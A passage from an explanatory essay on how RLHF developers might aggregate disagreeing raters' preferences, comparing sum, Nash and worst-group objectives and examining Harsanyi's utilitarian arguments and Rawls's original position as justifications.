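# Harsanyi's utilitarianism and Rawls's maximin as grounds for choosing how an AI system weighs conflicting preferences

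## The choice a developer faces when raters disagree

Developers train AI language models partly on human judgments. Raters read two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. Raters often disagree, so a developer who wants one model for all of them needs an aggregation objective, a formula that combines their preferences into the single quantity that training maximises.

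The problem of combining what different people want is much older than AI. Two of the best-known answers come from the economist John Harsanyi and the political philosopher John Rawls, who both asked what a person would choose for a society without knowing whose place in it they would occupy. Harsanyi concluded that such a person would want the highest average utility, while Rawls concluded that they would give priority to the worst-off. A developer can roughly follow Harsanyi by adding up everyone's scores, or Rawls by raising the lowest one. A third option is to multiply the scores.

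### How a model learns from comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) set the pattern for it at OpenAI with a model named InstructGPT. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors as raters (people whose judgments of model outputs are used in training). The contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate such answers. For about 33,000 further prompts, the raters ranked four to nine of the model's outputs at a time. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

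Those pairs serve to fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an output and returns one number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If outputs A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

If the two rewards are equal, the probability of choosing A is one half. If A's reward is higher by 1, raters should choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the choices in the data most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the formula as it stands assumes every rater chooses by the same underlying rewards. It therefore treats each rater's label as a noisy measurement of those rewards.

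In the last step the developer trains the language model itself against these rewards. Researchers call the model a policy at this stage, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability for each prompt. The training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward of its outputs − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. Without it, the policy can drift towards odd outputs that happen to score well.

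The exact solution to this objective is the starting model's probability for each output, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If two outputs start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.2, then with β at 0.05 the higher-reward output ends up about 55 times as likely as the other. So when raters disagree, a small difference in reward can make the trained model produce one side's preferred output almost every time.

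Developers have since changed the method. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the pairs, but it relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that it has the same aggregation problem. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, still includes reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, though it uses an existing one and collects no new human labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that paid workers do, and describes post-training as aimed at the values in a written constitution. A constitution mostly shifts the problem, since somebody still has to decide whose principles to include and what happens when they conflict.

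### Why disagreement makes this a choice

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. For most pairs, the team collected only one label, so the data could not show whether a second person would have chosen differently. Experts also disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

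Some of this disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same output in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 59% of those where their first preference had been slight. The sample was small and the task was different, so the 68% figure can't simply be subtracted from the others. But it does mean that 73% agreement between two people is, on its own, weak evidence that they want different things.

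In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined why raters disagreed in two datasets where several people had judged each pair of answers. Even after setting aside cases where everyone was indifferent or nearly so, they found that raters split on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In the samples they read by hand, length was the most common source of disagreement. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and one answer was 356 words long while the other was 53. Factual errors and garbled outputs played a part in 14% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most of the rest came from differences in taste or from prompts that people could reasonably read in two ways.

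Raters also disagree about values, not just length. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had 15,000 people in five countries choose among replies written to reflect different values, and found wide variation within every country. They give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, others a secular one. More data won't reveal which reply is correct, because these preferences aren't noisy reports of a single right answer.

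If raters disagree only because of noise, more labels bring a single reward model fitted to everyone's labels closer to the truth. If raters want different things, the fitted reward is a compromise, and the fitting procedure determines which one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, identify this compromise in the ideal case, with unlimited data and a reward that can take any value for each output. At the best fit, each output's predicted win rate, averaged over the candidates it might face, equals its actual average win rate. Outputs with higher rewards also have higher predicted win rates, so ranking outputs by reward is the same as ranking them by average win rate, which is the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

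A developer who just pools the labels has therefore already picked an aggregation rule, and it need not be the sum. Imagine ten raters who always choose the output they like better. Six of them score output X at 5 and output Y at 4, while the other four score X at 0 and Y at 5. X wins 60% of the comparisons, so the pooled reward ranks X first, although the raters' scores add up to 30 for X and 44 for Y. Many developers also reduce each pair to its majority label before fitting. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda count with a rule that counts how many majority contests an output wins.

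Pooling can also hide a compromise. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half the raters assign outputs A, B and C the rewards 1, ½ and 0, and the other half assign them 0, ½ and 1. Every pooled comparison is a tie, so the three outputs look equally good, and chance may decide which one the model learns to give. If it learns to give A or C, half the raters get nothing. If the developer had tracked which raters gave which answers, it could see that B gives everyone ½. Adding up the rewards would still not favor B, since all three outputs have the same total, but multiplying them or comparing each output's lowest reward would.

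A developer could avoid some of this difficulty by training different models for different users. Ouyang and colleagues raise this possibility, but add that such models might still affect people outside the group they serve, and that someone must still decide which groups to recognise. For a single shared model, Liu and colleagues describe the difficulty in statistical terms, as the need to define the target before asking how to estimate it.

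### The sum, Nash and worst-group objectives

Suppose the developer keeps the labels separate and fits one reward model for each group of raters. A group might be a single person or everyone who shares some outlook. Each policy then has a list of scores V₁, …, Vₙ, where Vᵢ is the average reward that group i's model gives to the policy's outputs across all prompts. The developer has to turn this list into one number.

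- **Sum objective:** maximise V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ. Dividing by n gives the average, which leads to the same choice.
- **Nash objective:** maximise (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) × … × (Vₙ − dₙ), where d₁, d₂ and the rest are the zero points from which the developer measures each group's score. The developer has to supply them, because comparisons leave the zero of a reward open: adding the same amount to all of a group's rewards changes none of the choices the formula predicts.
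- **Worst-group objective:** maximise the smallest of V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ.

Any of these can include the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) gives the worst-group version, which it credits to a 2024 method named MaxMin-RLHF, and subtracts the penalty from each group's reward before taking the minimum. Because the penalty is the same for every group, it doesn't change which group is worst off.

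The three can differ greatly, as a small example shows. It has two groups of equal size and three policies, and both zero points are 0.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| Q | 7 | 3 | 10 | **21** | 3 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

The developer trains P under the sum objective, Q under the Nash objective, and R under the worst-group objective. Moving from P to Q lowers group 1's score from 10 to 7 and raises group 2's from 1 to 3. The sum falls, but the product more than doubles because group 2's score triples while group 1 keeps 70% of its score. Moving from Q to R lowers group 1's score to 4 and raises group 2's to 4. The sum and the product both fall, but R is still the best choice under the worst-group objective, which depends only on the lower of the two scores.

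The choices stay the same if the developer can also blend the policies, for example by training a model to behave like P half the time and like R the other half. That blend would score 7 and 2.5, which is worse than Q for group 2 and no better for group 1. No other mixture of the three changes the choices either.

If each rater counts equally, the sum objective switches from P to Q when group 2 exceeds 60% of the raters, and to R when it exceeds 75%. The worst-group objective yields R however small group 2 is, as long as the developer recognises it as a group. The developer's choice therefore includes who forms a group and how much weight each group gets. Zhong and colleagues, who set out all three objectives, say that their own equal weighting of groups is a normative decision.

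"Nash learning from human feedback" is a separate method from multiplying the groups' scores, although both are named after the mathematician John Nash, the first for his work on equilibrium in games and the second for his work on bargaining. Halpern and colleagues describe the method as treating training as a game between two policies, won by the policy whose output a randomly drawn rater would prefer. The method looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. That opponent is another policy, whereas the worst case in the worst-group objective is a group of people.

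### Utility, and two questions

Harsanyi's argument concerns utilities rather than rewards. A utility is a number that represents a person's preferences, and Harsanyi uses the version that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined through choices among gambles. For example, a person might like outcome A best, B second and C least. We give A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, then offer a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. If the person is indifferent between the two when p = 0.7, the utility of B is 0.7.

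In 1947 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works for anyone whose preferences over gambles meet four conditions. The person can compare any two gambles, and their rankings don't run in circles. A good enough chance of the better outcome always makes up for some risk of the worse one. Mixing the same third gamble into two others never changes which of the two the person prefers. Such a person chooses as if maximising the average, or expected, value of their utility. The numbers describe one person at a time, and the construction gives no way to compare one person's 0.7 with another's.

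A reward resembles a utility, but its scale reflects how reliably raters pick one output over another. No one in the process compares gambles, which Harsanyi relies on to set the scale of a utility.

A developer looking at P, Q and R faces two questions: which argument about fair choice supports which objective, and whether that argument succeeds. Researchers already rely on such arguments. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955 as grounds for adding up users' utilities in RLHF, and *SharedRep-RLHF* traces the worst-group objective to the egalitarian principle in social choice theory. Whether these arguments succeed depends on their premises, some of which are contentious.

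It is also unclear whether either argument applies to ratings. Harsanyi and Rawls were writing about life prospects, meaning how well a person can expect their whole life to go, and their imagined chooser might turn out to be anyone, including the person who fares worst. When a rater prefers the 53-word answer about necklaces, it is far from obvious that overriding that preference worsens anyone's life prospects.

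## Harsanyi's two arguments for adding up utilities

Utilitarians since Jeremy Bentham have held that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. For a long time they gave no reason for combining different people's well-being by adding it up. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism at length but took the adding for granted.

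From the 1930s, many economists doubted that such a sum meant anything. They had come to treat a person's utility as only a ranking of options, and rankings can't be added. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark (2008), in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, illustrate the problem with an example in which Antoinette prefers x to y and Bernard prefers y to x. If Antoinette's utilities for x and y are 2 and 0, and Bernard's are 1 and 2, then x has the higher total, 3 against 2. But 1 and 5 would represent Bernard's ranking just as well, and with those numbers y has the higher total, 5 against 3.

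Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities offered a way out, because a person's choices among gambles reveal both the order of their preferences and how large one gap in their utility is compared with another. Most economists still thought this had little to do with judging what is good for a society. Harsanyi disagreed, and in 1953 he published a two-page paper with his first argument for adding up utilities. The argument itself takes up only a few lines, according to *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018). (The economist William Vickrey had suggested something similar in 1945, unknown to Harsanyi.) Harsanyi gave a second argument in a longer paper in 1955.

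Harsanyi's impartial observer argument and his aggregation theorem both end in a sum of utilities and both rely on gambles, so they are easy to confuse. Only the impartial observer argument uses a veil of ignorance, in which an imagined person doesn't know who they will be. A reader can accept either argument and reject the other.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi started by distinguishing personal preferences from moral ones. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) gives the example of a wealthy capitalist who prefers capitalism because socialism would make them a minor official at best. That preference is personal. The capitalist would be making a moral judgment if they chose between the two systems without knowing what position they would hold in either.

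The argument has three premises:

1. The moral ranking of societies is the one that a rational and sympathetic observer would have if they had the same chance, 1/n, of taking the place of each of the society's n members. This is the equal-chance assumption.
2. Taking someone's place means taking over their tastes as well as their circumstances. If the observer knew for certain that they were going to be Ann, they would rank the options exactly as Ann does.
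3. The observer's preferences among gambles meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so the observer maximises expected utility.

To the observer, then, a society x is a lottery over identities. If uᵢ(x) is the utility of being person i in that society, the lottery is worth

W(x) = (1/n) × [u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)],

which is the average utility of the members. With a fixed population, the society with the highest average also has the highest total.

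We can treat the scores for policies P, Q and R in the earlier table as utilities on a common scale for now. The two groups are equal in size, so the observer has a one-half chance of landing in each. The observer's expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5 under P, 5 under Q and 4 under R. They choose P, which also maximizes the sum. They know that P gives them a one-half chance of a score of 1, but by moving to Q they would lose 3 in group 1 and gain only 2 in group 2.

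Some version of the premise about tastes is hard to avoid, odd as it sounds. Harsanyi's example is a student dormitory that serves a lot of fish. To judge whether the policy is fair, I have to ask whether the students like fish, not whether I do. *Extending the Original Position* (Hammond 2013) gives a harder case, in which a cricket enthusiast and a baseball fanatic are going to a match together. The observer has to compare being the cricket lover at a baseball game with being the baseball lover at a cricket match. In Vickrey's version, the chooser is more like a prospective immigrant, who might land in anyone's circumstances but keeps their own preferences. Two immigrants with different tastes could then rank the same societies differently. Harsanyi hoped that adopting people's tastes as well as their circumstances would lead every observer to the same ranking.

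The observer must also make interpersonal comparisons, judging whether one person's gain is larger than another's. Harsanyi thought this was possible in principle because the same psychological laws govern everyone. On this view, if I had your biology and life history, I would have your utility function, so comparing the two of us amounts to comparing two lives I might have led. Hammond, building on a 1968 critique by Prasanta Pattanaik, objects that the premises still don't fix each person's utility scale, so an observer could stretch one person's scale far enough to let that person decide everything.

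### Where the equal chances come from

Rawls's imagined choosers also stand behind a veil of ignorance, in what he called the original position, but he gave them no probabilities. As Harsanyi reports the objection, Rawls agreed that someone in complete ignorance who insists on using probabilities should make them equal, but he rejected using probabilities at all without empirical evidence for them. People in the original position have no evidence about their odds of being rich or poor, so Rawls thought that Harsanyi's observer was gambling on the most basic institutions of society.

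Harsanyi replied that nobody who acts consistently can avoid using probabilities. Suppose I offer you a choice between two free bets. One pays $100 if candidate X wins the next election, and the other pays $100 if X loses. It would be silly to refuse both. If you take the first, you are acting as if X has at least a 50% chance of winning, and if you take the second, as if X has at most a 50% chance. Similarly, people who plan only for the worst position in society are acting as if they were almost certain to end up in it. Harsanyi saw no justification for that estimate, and he thought that planning only for the worst outcome in everyday life would stop anyone from crossing a street.

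This reply may well show that a consistent chooser acts on some set of probabilities, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are equal. Someone who chose as if they had a 90% chance of being poor would be just as consistent. To justify equal chances, Harsanyi needed a further principle, and he offered two. One is the principle of indifference, by which you treat possibilities as equally likely when you have no reason to favour any of them. The other appears in a footnote, where he suggests that the equal-chance assumption might express a purely moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight at the outset.

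If the assumption is a moral principle, 1/n isn't an estimate, so the chooser's lack of evidence doesn't matter. Harsanyi and Rawls would then disagree about which moral ideal the imagined choice should model, and a theorem about rational decisions couldn't settle that. I find this reading more plausible because nobody actually faces the lottery.

It does change what the argument proves, though, because Harsanyi now assumes equal weight for everyone instead of deriving it from rational choice. The argument still has to establish that equal concern should take the form of an average, rather than a product or a priority for the worst-off, and that step depends on the observer maximising expected utility.

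Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, thinks the real disagreement is over the condition that a good enough chance of a better outcome always makes up for some risk of a worse one. Someone might think that no improvement in income could justify even a tiny risk of losing their basic liberties. This person rejects the condition and so escapes Harsanyi's conclusion. But Daskal doubts that people value many things this way. People take a pill for a headache despite a minute chance that it will wreck a project they care about far more. Daskal concludes that rejecting the condition might help Rawls defend part of his principle of equal basic liberties, but that it can't support his priority for the worst-off in social and economic matters.

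### The aggregation theorem

The theorem of 1955 needs no observer and no lottery over identities. It concerns a set of gambles that each person ranks by their own preferences, together with a social ranking of the same gambles, which Harsanyi thought of as some individual's moral preferences. Again there are three premises:

1. Each person's ranking meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
2. The social ranking meets them too.
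3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the social ranking puts them level. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

It follows that the utility function for the social ranking is a weighted sum of the individual ones, apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ.

Why should a sum come out of this, when none of the premises mentions adding? Gustafsson and Kowalczyk have a proof with fruit that makes it fairly clear. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so we can set each person's utility at 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Suppose that Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.8. We want the social value of giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry. Consider two ways of using a fair coin:

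| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Apart | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

In both gambles Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and otherwise gets a coconut, so she is indifferent between them. Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry in both, so he is indifferent too. By the third premise, the social ranking must put Together and Apart level. By the second, the social value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes. If we give the outcome with two coconuts a social value of 0, the halves cancel and we get

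value(apple, strawberry) = value(apple, coconut) + value(coconut, strawberry).

So the value of the combined outcome splits into a part for Ann and a part for Bob. We can find Ann's part by holding Bob's coconut fixed. Ann is indifferent between an apple for certain and a 60% chance of a banana, and Bob gets a coconut either way, so the two options must tie in the social ranking. The apple is therefore worth 0.6a₁, where a₁ is the social value of giving Ann a banana. By the same reasoning, Bob's part is 0.8a₂, where a₂ is the social value of giving Bob a banana, and the total is 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂.

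The addition comes from averaging utilities by their probabilities. Pareto indifference extends it from gambles to groups of people, because it makes no difference whether Ann and Bob receive their good outcomes at the same time or on different sides of the coin.

The premises don't determine the weights a₁ and a₂. Pareto indifference even allows a weight to be zero or negative. Fleurbaey and colleagues explain that making every weight positive requires the stronger premise that a gamble is socially better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. To determine the ratio between the weights, each person must also have some choice that matters to them and to nobody else. Harsanyi's original proof relied on this assumption without stating it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider it harmless, since ethical theory can use imaginary cases. With real groups of raters, it may fail. If two groups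 want exactly opposite things, every choice that matters to one matters to the other, and only the difference between their weights has any effect.

The theorem needs another premise to yield equal weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, by which swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. The essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* compares the theorem without this premise to an election in which everyone has a vote but some votes count for more. If group 1 has a weight of 1, the best policy is P when group 2's weight is below 1.5, Q when it is between 1.5 and 3, and R when it is above 3. Without impartiality, a developer could therefore choose any of the three policies and call it the maximum of a weighted sum.

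Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, held that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much one knows about the people concerned. He also thought he could derive equal weights without another ethical premise, since a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone would use the unweighted average of everyone's utilities. But this relies on the equal-chance assumption from the impartial observer argument, and the justification for that assumption is disputed.

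### Fairness and the coin toss

Ann and Bob have no reason to prefer either Together or Apart, but an onlooker might prefer Together. It always leaves them equally well off, whereas Apart always leaves one of them with a coconut while the other gets something better. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the Pareto premise when it applies to gambles. The usual defence of the premise is that Together isn't better for either Ann or Bob. Those who think that only effects on individuals can make an outcome better will keep the premise, at least when everyone agrees on the probabilities (the theorem fails when they don't).

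In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked a different premise, that the social ranking should meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. He objected to the condition usually called independence, under which mixing the same third gamble into two others never changes which is better. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a medicine, there is only one dose, and neither has the stronger claim, so giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob. Independence then implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ann, because the toss only replaces a half chance that Ann gets it with an equally good half chance that Bob does. Yet many people think the toss is fairer, because it gives Bob a chance.

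In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) still argued that such conditions are "absolutely inescapable" for policy decisions. A more conciliatory reply is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that losing a fair toss counts as a different outcome from being passed over. Independence then still holds, but the utilities have to include fairness, which a developer who only has scores for individual outputs hasn't measured.

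Diamond's case has a close parallel in training. Suppose output A gives group 1 a score of 1 and group 2 a score of 0, and output C does the reverse. If a policy always produces A, or always produces C, the lower of the two groups' average scores is 0. A policy that produces each output half the time gives both groups an average of ½. The worst-group objective favours this mixed policy, as does the Nash objective with zero points of 0. The two groups' average scores add up to 1 under all three policies.

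So the worst-group and Nash objectives, as developers usually write them, satisfy Pareto indifference, because they depend only on each group's average score, but they violate independence. Someone who thinks the mixed policy is better than always giving A agrees with Diamond and can't also appeal to Harsanyi's theorem.

### Whether the utilities measure well-being

If all the premises are true, including the one about impartiality, we should add up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The economist Amartya Sen argued from 1976 onwards that this needn't be utilitarianism, and John Weymark later worked the objection out formally. These utilities represent how people rank gambles, whereas utilitarians want to add up well-being. The theorem doesn't guarantee that equal increases in well-being correspond to equal increases in utility.

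Suppose, for example, that the scores for P, Q and R are amounts of well-being, and that everyone is cautious about gambling with their well-being, so that their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is its square root. The sum of utilities is then 3.16 + 1 = 4.16 for P, 2.65 + 1.73 = 4.38 for Q, and 2 + 2 = 4 for R. Q is now the best option under Harsanyi's theorem, although P still has the most total well-being. If utility were instead the logarithm of well-being, adding utilities would give the same ranking as multiplying amounts of well-being. Harsanyi's theorem, which people cite for the sum objective, would then support the Nash objective applied to well-being.

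Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism by itself, but they think it does establish a link between risk and inequality. If people ought to be neutral about risks to their own well-being, we should maximise total well-being. If they ought to be cautious, gains to the badly off should count for more, a view philosophers call prioritarianism.

To reach utilitarianism, we must also assume that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when its expected well-being is higher. This seems hard to believe, because it implies that staking all your well-being on a double-or-nothing bet is just as good for you as keeping what you have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest some indirect support. Given impartiality, the theorem implies that the correct attitude to risk is the same for everyone, and neutrality stands out as the only attitude that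 favors neither caution nor risk-taking. I think that is a rather weak reason for such an important premise.

Rawls made the related objection that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities mostly reflect how people feel about gambling, which he thought had no moral significance. Harsanyi answered with the example of someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. He infers that this person attaches at least a thousand times as much utility to the $1,000 as to the $5, perhaps because they badly need a large sum and would hardly notice losing a small one. On this view, the choice shows how much different things matter to a person, which is surely relevant to ethics. But someone with no special need for the money might buy the same ticket because they enjoy taking risks, and we can't distinguish the two cases from the purchase alone.

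Sen and Harsanyi argued about this in print but mostly didn't address each other's points. Sen thought he could judge by introspection, without considering gambles, how much better off one outcome left a person than another. Harsanyi saw no benefit in using one set of numbers to make policy and another to describe welfare.

Greaves argues that their dispute was largely about words. Before decision theory, people could say that one life went better than another, but "twice as much better" had no definite meaning. Greaves compares this to the size of boxes in a warehouse, an analogy that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk repeat. You can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door, but "twice the size" might mean twice the side length, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. If well-being is like that, Harsanyi was using utility to give the phrase a precise meaning,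 not mistaking it for some other quantity that was the real measure of well-being. He then showed that, given this meaning, utilities should be added up.

There are other ways to make it precise. Health economists, for example, sometimes ask how many years in poor health would be as good as one year in good health. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this assumes a life's well-being is the sum of the well-being in its years, so the alternatives also rest on contentious assumptions. Greaves's defence seems good to me, but it is limited. Greaves concedes that it only gets Harsanyi to a weighted sum, and it applies only to numbers that come from choices among gambles.

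### How alignment researchers use the theorem

Reward models don't produce numbers of that kind, which is a problem for alignment papers that appeal to Harsanyi. *The Sign Estimator* cites the aggregation theorem to support summing utilities and lists the theorem's conditions in an appendix. One condition is that the social ranking treats users symmetrically, so the paper does have a premise for equal weights. The paper also acknowledges in a footnote that its utilities are for definite outputs, whereas the theorem is about lotteries.

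I think that footnote deserves more attention. The paper's utilities come from the Bradley–Terry formula, so their scale reflects how reliably a user chooses one output over another, not what risk the user would accept to get it. The two measures might be similar, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. If they differ, the theorem supports adding up the risk-based utilities, not the Bradley–Terry utilities that the developer is adding up.

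A trained model gives different outputs with different probabilities, so its policy is a lottery over outputs. In principle, researchers could close the gap by asking raters whether they would rather have a model that always gives the middling answer or one that gives the best answer 70% of the time and the worst answer the other 30%.

Even a developer who accepts the whole argument can't rely on standard RLHF to maximize the sum of utilities. *The Sign Estimator* gives an example in which 70% of users give an option a utility of 1, the other 30% give it −10, and everyone gives the alternative 0. The option's average utility is −2.3, so choosing it would produce a lower total than choosing the alternative. But users choose it about 51% of the time, so a single reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices ranks it first. Making the minority's dislike ten times as strong would hardly change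 that, because they already reject the option almost every time. More generally, pooled training gives too little weight to the users with the strongest preferences.

The paper's method fits the reward to the direction of each choice and ignores its strength. The method recovers the ranking by average utility if users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations with personas modelled on real people, it disagreed with that ranking on 8% of comparisons, against 12% for standard RLHF. It would still get the 70–30 example wrong, because the utilities there are not symmetric.

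Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, are more careful about weights. They cite Harsanyi's theorem as grounds for considering only weighted sums of people's utilities, but leave the choice of weights to others. They also derive training methods that maximise the weighted sum while limiting how much any person or group may lose. One special case protects the worst-off person as far as possible. They try these methods on human preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems.

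Harsanyi's theorem supports the weighted sum that Wojtowicz and colleagues start from, but the limits on harm need a separate justification. In the setting they study, the policy that is best for the worst-off person also maximises some weighted sum, just as R does in the table once group 2's weight is above 3. However, the weights that produce this result depend on which policies are available, while Harsanyi's weights have to stay the same whatever the options are. If a new policy becomes possible, the developer may need different weights to keep protecting the worst-off.

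### Why one reward function can't express the worst-group objective

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning. They consider an agent with several reward functions and a rule that ranks policies by their scores on all of them. They show that a single reward function can put every policy in the same order only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the scores. The single reward function corresponds to the social utility in Harsanyi's theorem, and the separate ones correspond to individuals' utilities. The result is more than a restatement of Harsanyi's, because his theorem assumes a finite number of outcomes and considers every possible gamble over them, while an agent may have infinitely many possible histories and can produce only some of the gambles over them.

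A rule that ranks policies by their lowest score is generally not a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate allow one exception, where the same reward is the lowest under every policy. P, Q and R fit this exception because group 2 never scores higher than group 1. A developer could therefore train on group 2's reward alone and get the same ranking as the lowest-score rule.

A fourth policy, S, gives group 1 a score of 1 and group 2 a score of 10. P and S both have a minimum of 1, so the worst-group objective ranks them equally. A weighted sum ranks them equally only if the two groups have equal weights. But with equal positive weights, P beats R by 11 to 8, whereas the worst-group objective ranks R above P. So no choice of positive weights matches the worst-group objective on both comparisons.

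The reason is the same as in Diamond's coin example. Under a single reward function, a policy's score is its average reward, so a half-and-half mixture of two policies scores exactly halfway between them. If policies are scored by the minimum instead, the mixture can score above halfway, because mixing two policies that each neglect a different group may neglect neither.

Skalse and Abate explain it with an agent that can earn one unit of either of two rewards at each step. To keep the lower total as high as possible, the agent should earn whichever reward is behind, so its best action depends on what it has earned so far. An ordinary reward function depends only on the present state and action, and there is always a policy that maximises it while ignoring the past.

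Skalse and Abate's result concerns the ranking of all policies and does not rule out a worst-group model. For any fixed policy that doesn't randomise, some reward function makes that policy the best. They ask for the whole ranking because training in a complex setting rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to order the imperfect ones correctly.

The result doesn't support the sum either, because using a single reward function already commits the developer to independence, the premise Diamond disputed. A developer who agrees with Diamond can keep a separate reward for each group and combine the groups' average scores during training, as the worst-group methods do.

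## Rawls's argument for giving priority to the worst-off

Rawls first published his version of the choice behind a veil of ignorance in 1957, four years after Harsanyi's, and developed it into a full theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The people in his thought experiment reject the principle of maximizing average utility. They choose principles that secure equal liberties for everyone and then allow economic inequality only where it benefits the worst-off.

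In his restatement, *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) gave reasons other than extreme caution for the priority of the worst-off. The appeal to caution holds that people who might turn out to be anyone prepare for the worst, and he used it mainly to defend the basic liberties. Many readers had taken it to be his reason for the economic principle as well. Rawls admitted that his earlier book could suggest this, but he called it a very weak argument for that principle.

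### The original position

Rawls calls the people who make the choice the parties. Each party is a trustee who tries to secure one citizen's interests without knowing that citizen's class, race, sex, talents, religion or aims in life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* notes that the parties also don't know their society's history. They do know the general findings of psychology, economics and other sciences. They also know that resources are moderately scarce, that citizens will disagree deeply about religion and morality, and that conditions are good enough for a constitutional democracy to work.

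Harsanyi's observer knows what everyone wants and imagines wanting it too. The parties can't do this, so they need another measure of how well a citizen is doing. Rawls gives them primary goods, the things citizens need whatever their aims. There are five kinds: basic rights and liberties; freedom of movement and a free choice of occupation; the powers that go with positions of responsibility; income and wealth; and the social bases of self-respect, such as public recognition that everyone has the same rights. Anyone can observe how much of these a citizen has without knowing how happy the citizen is.

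The parties don't invent principles. They choose from a list of well-known conceptions of justice, which includes average utility, and compare them two at a time. Rawls therefore claims only that his own principles beat the rivals he considers, not every possible rival. His principles are, roughly:

1. Everyone has the same basic liberties, including freedom of conscience and speech, the vote, and the protection of the rule of law.
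2. Social and economic inequalities must satisfy two requirements. Everyone must have a fair opportunity to reach the better positions, and the inequalities must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. The requirement about benefit is the difference principle.

Rawls ranks the basic liberties above fair opportunity, and fair opportunity above the difference principle. So no economic gain can justify taking away a basic liberty, even if the gain goes to the poorest. He does allow a society to limit one basic liberty to protect another, and to regulate how people use their liberties. For example, a rule that only one person may speak at a time regulates free speech, while a ban on arguing for a religious doctrine restricts it.

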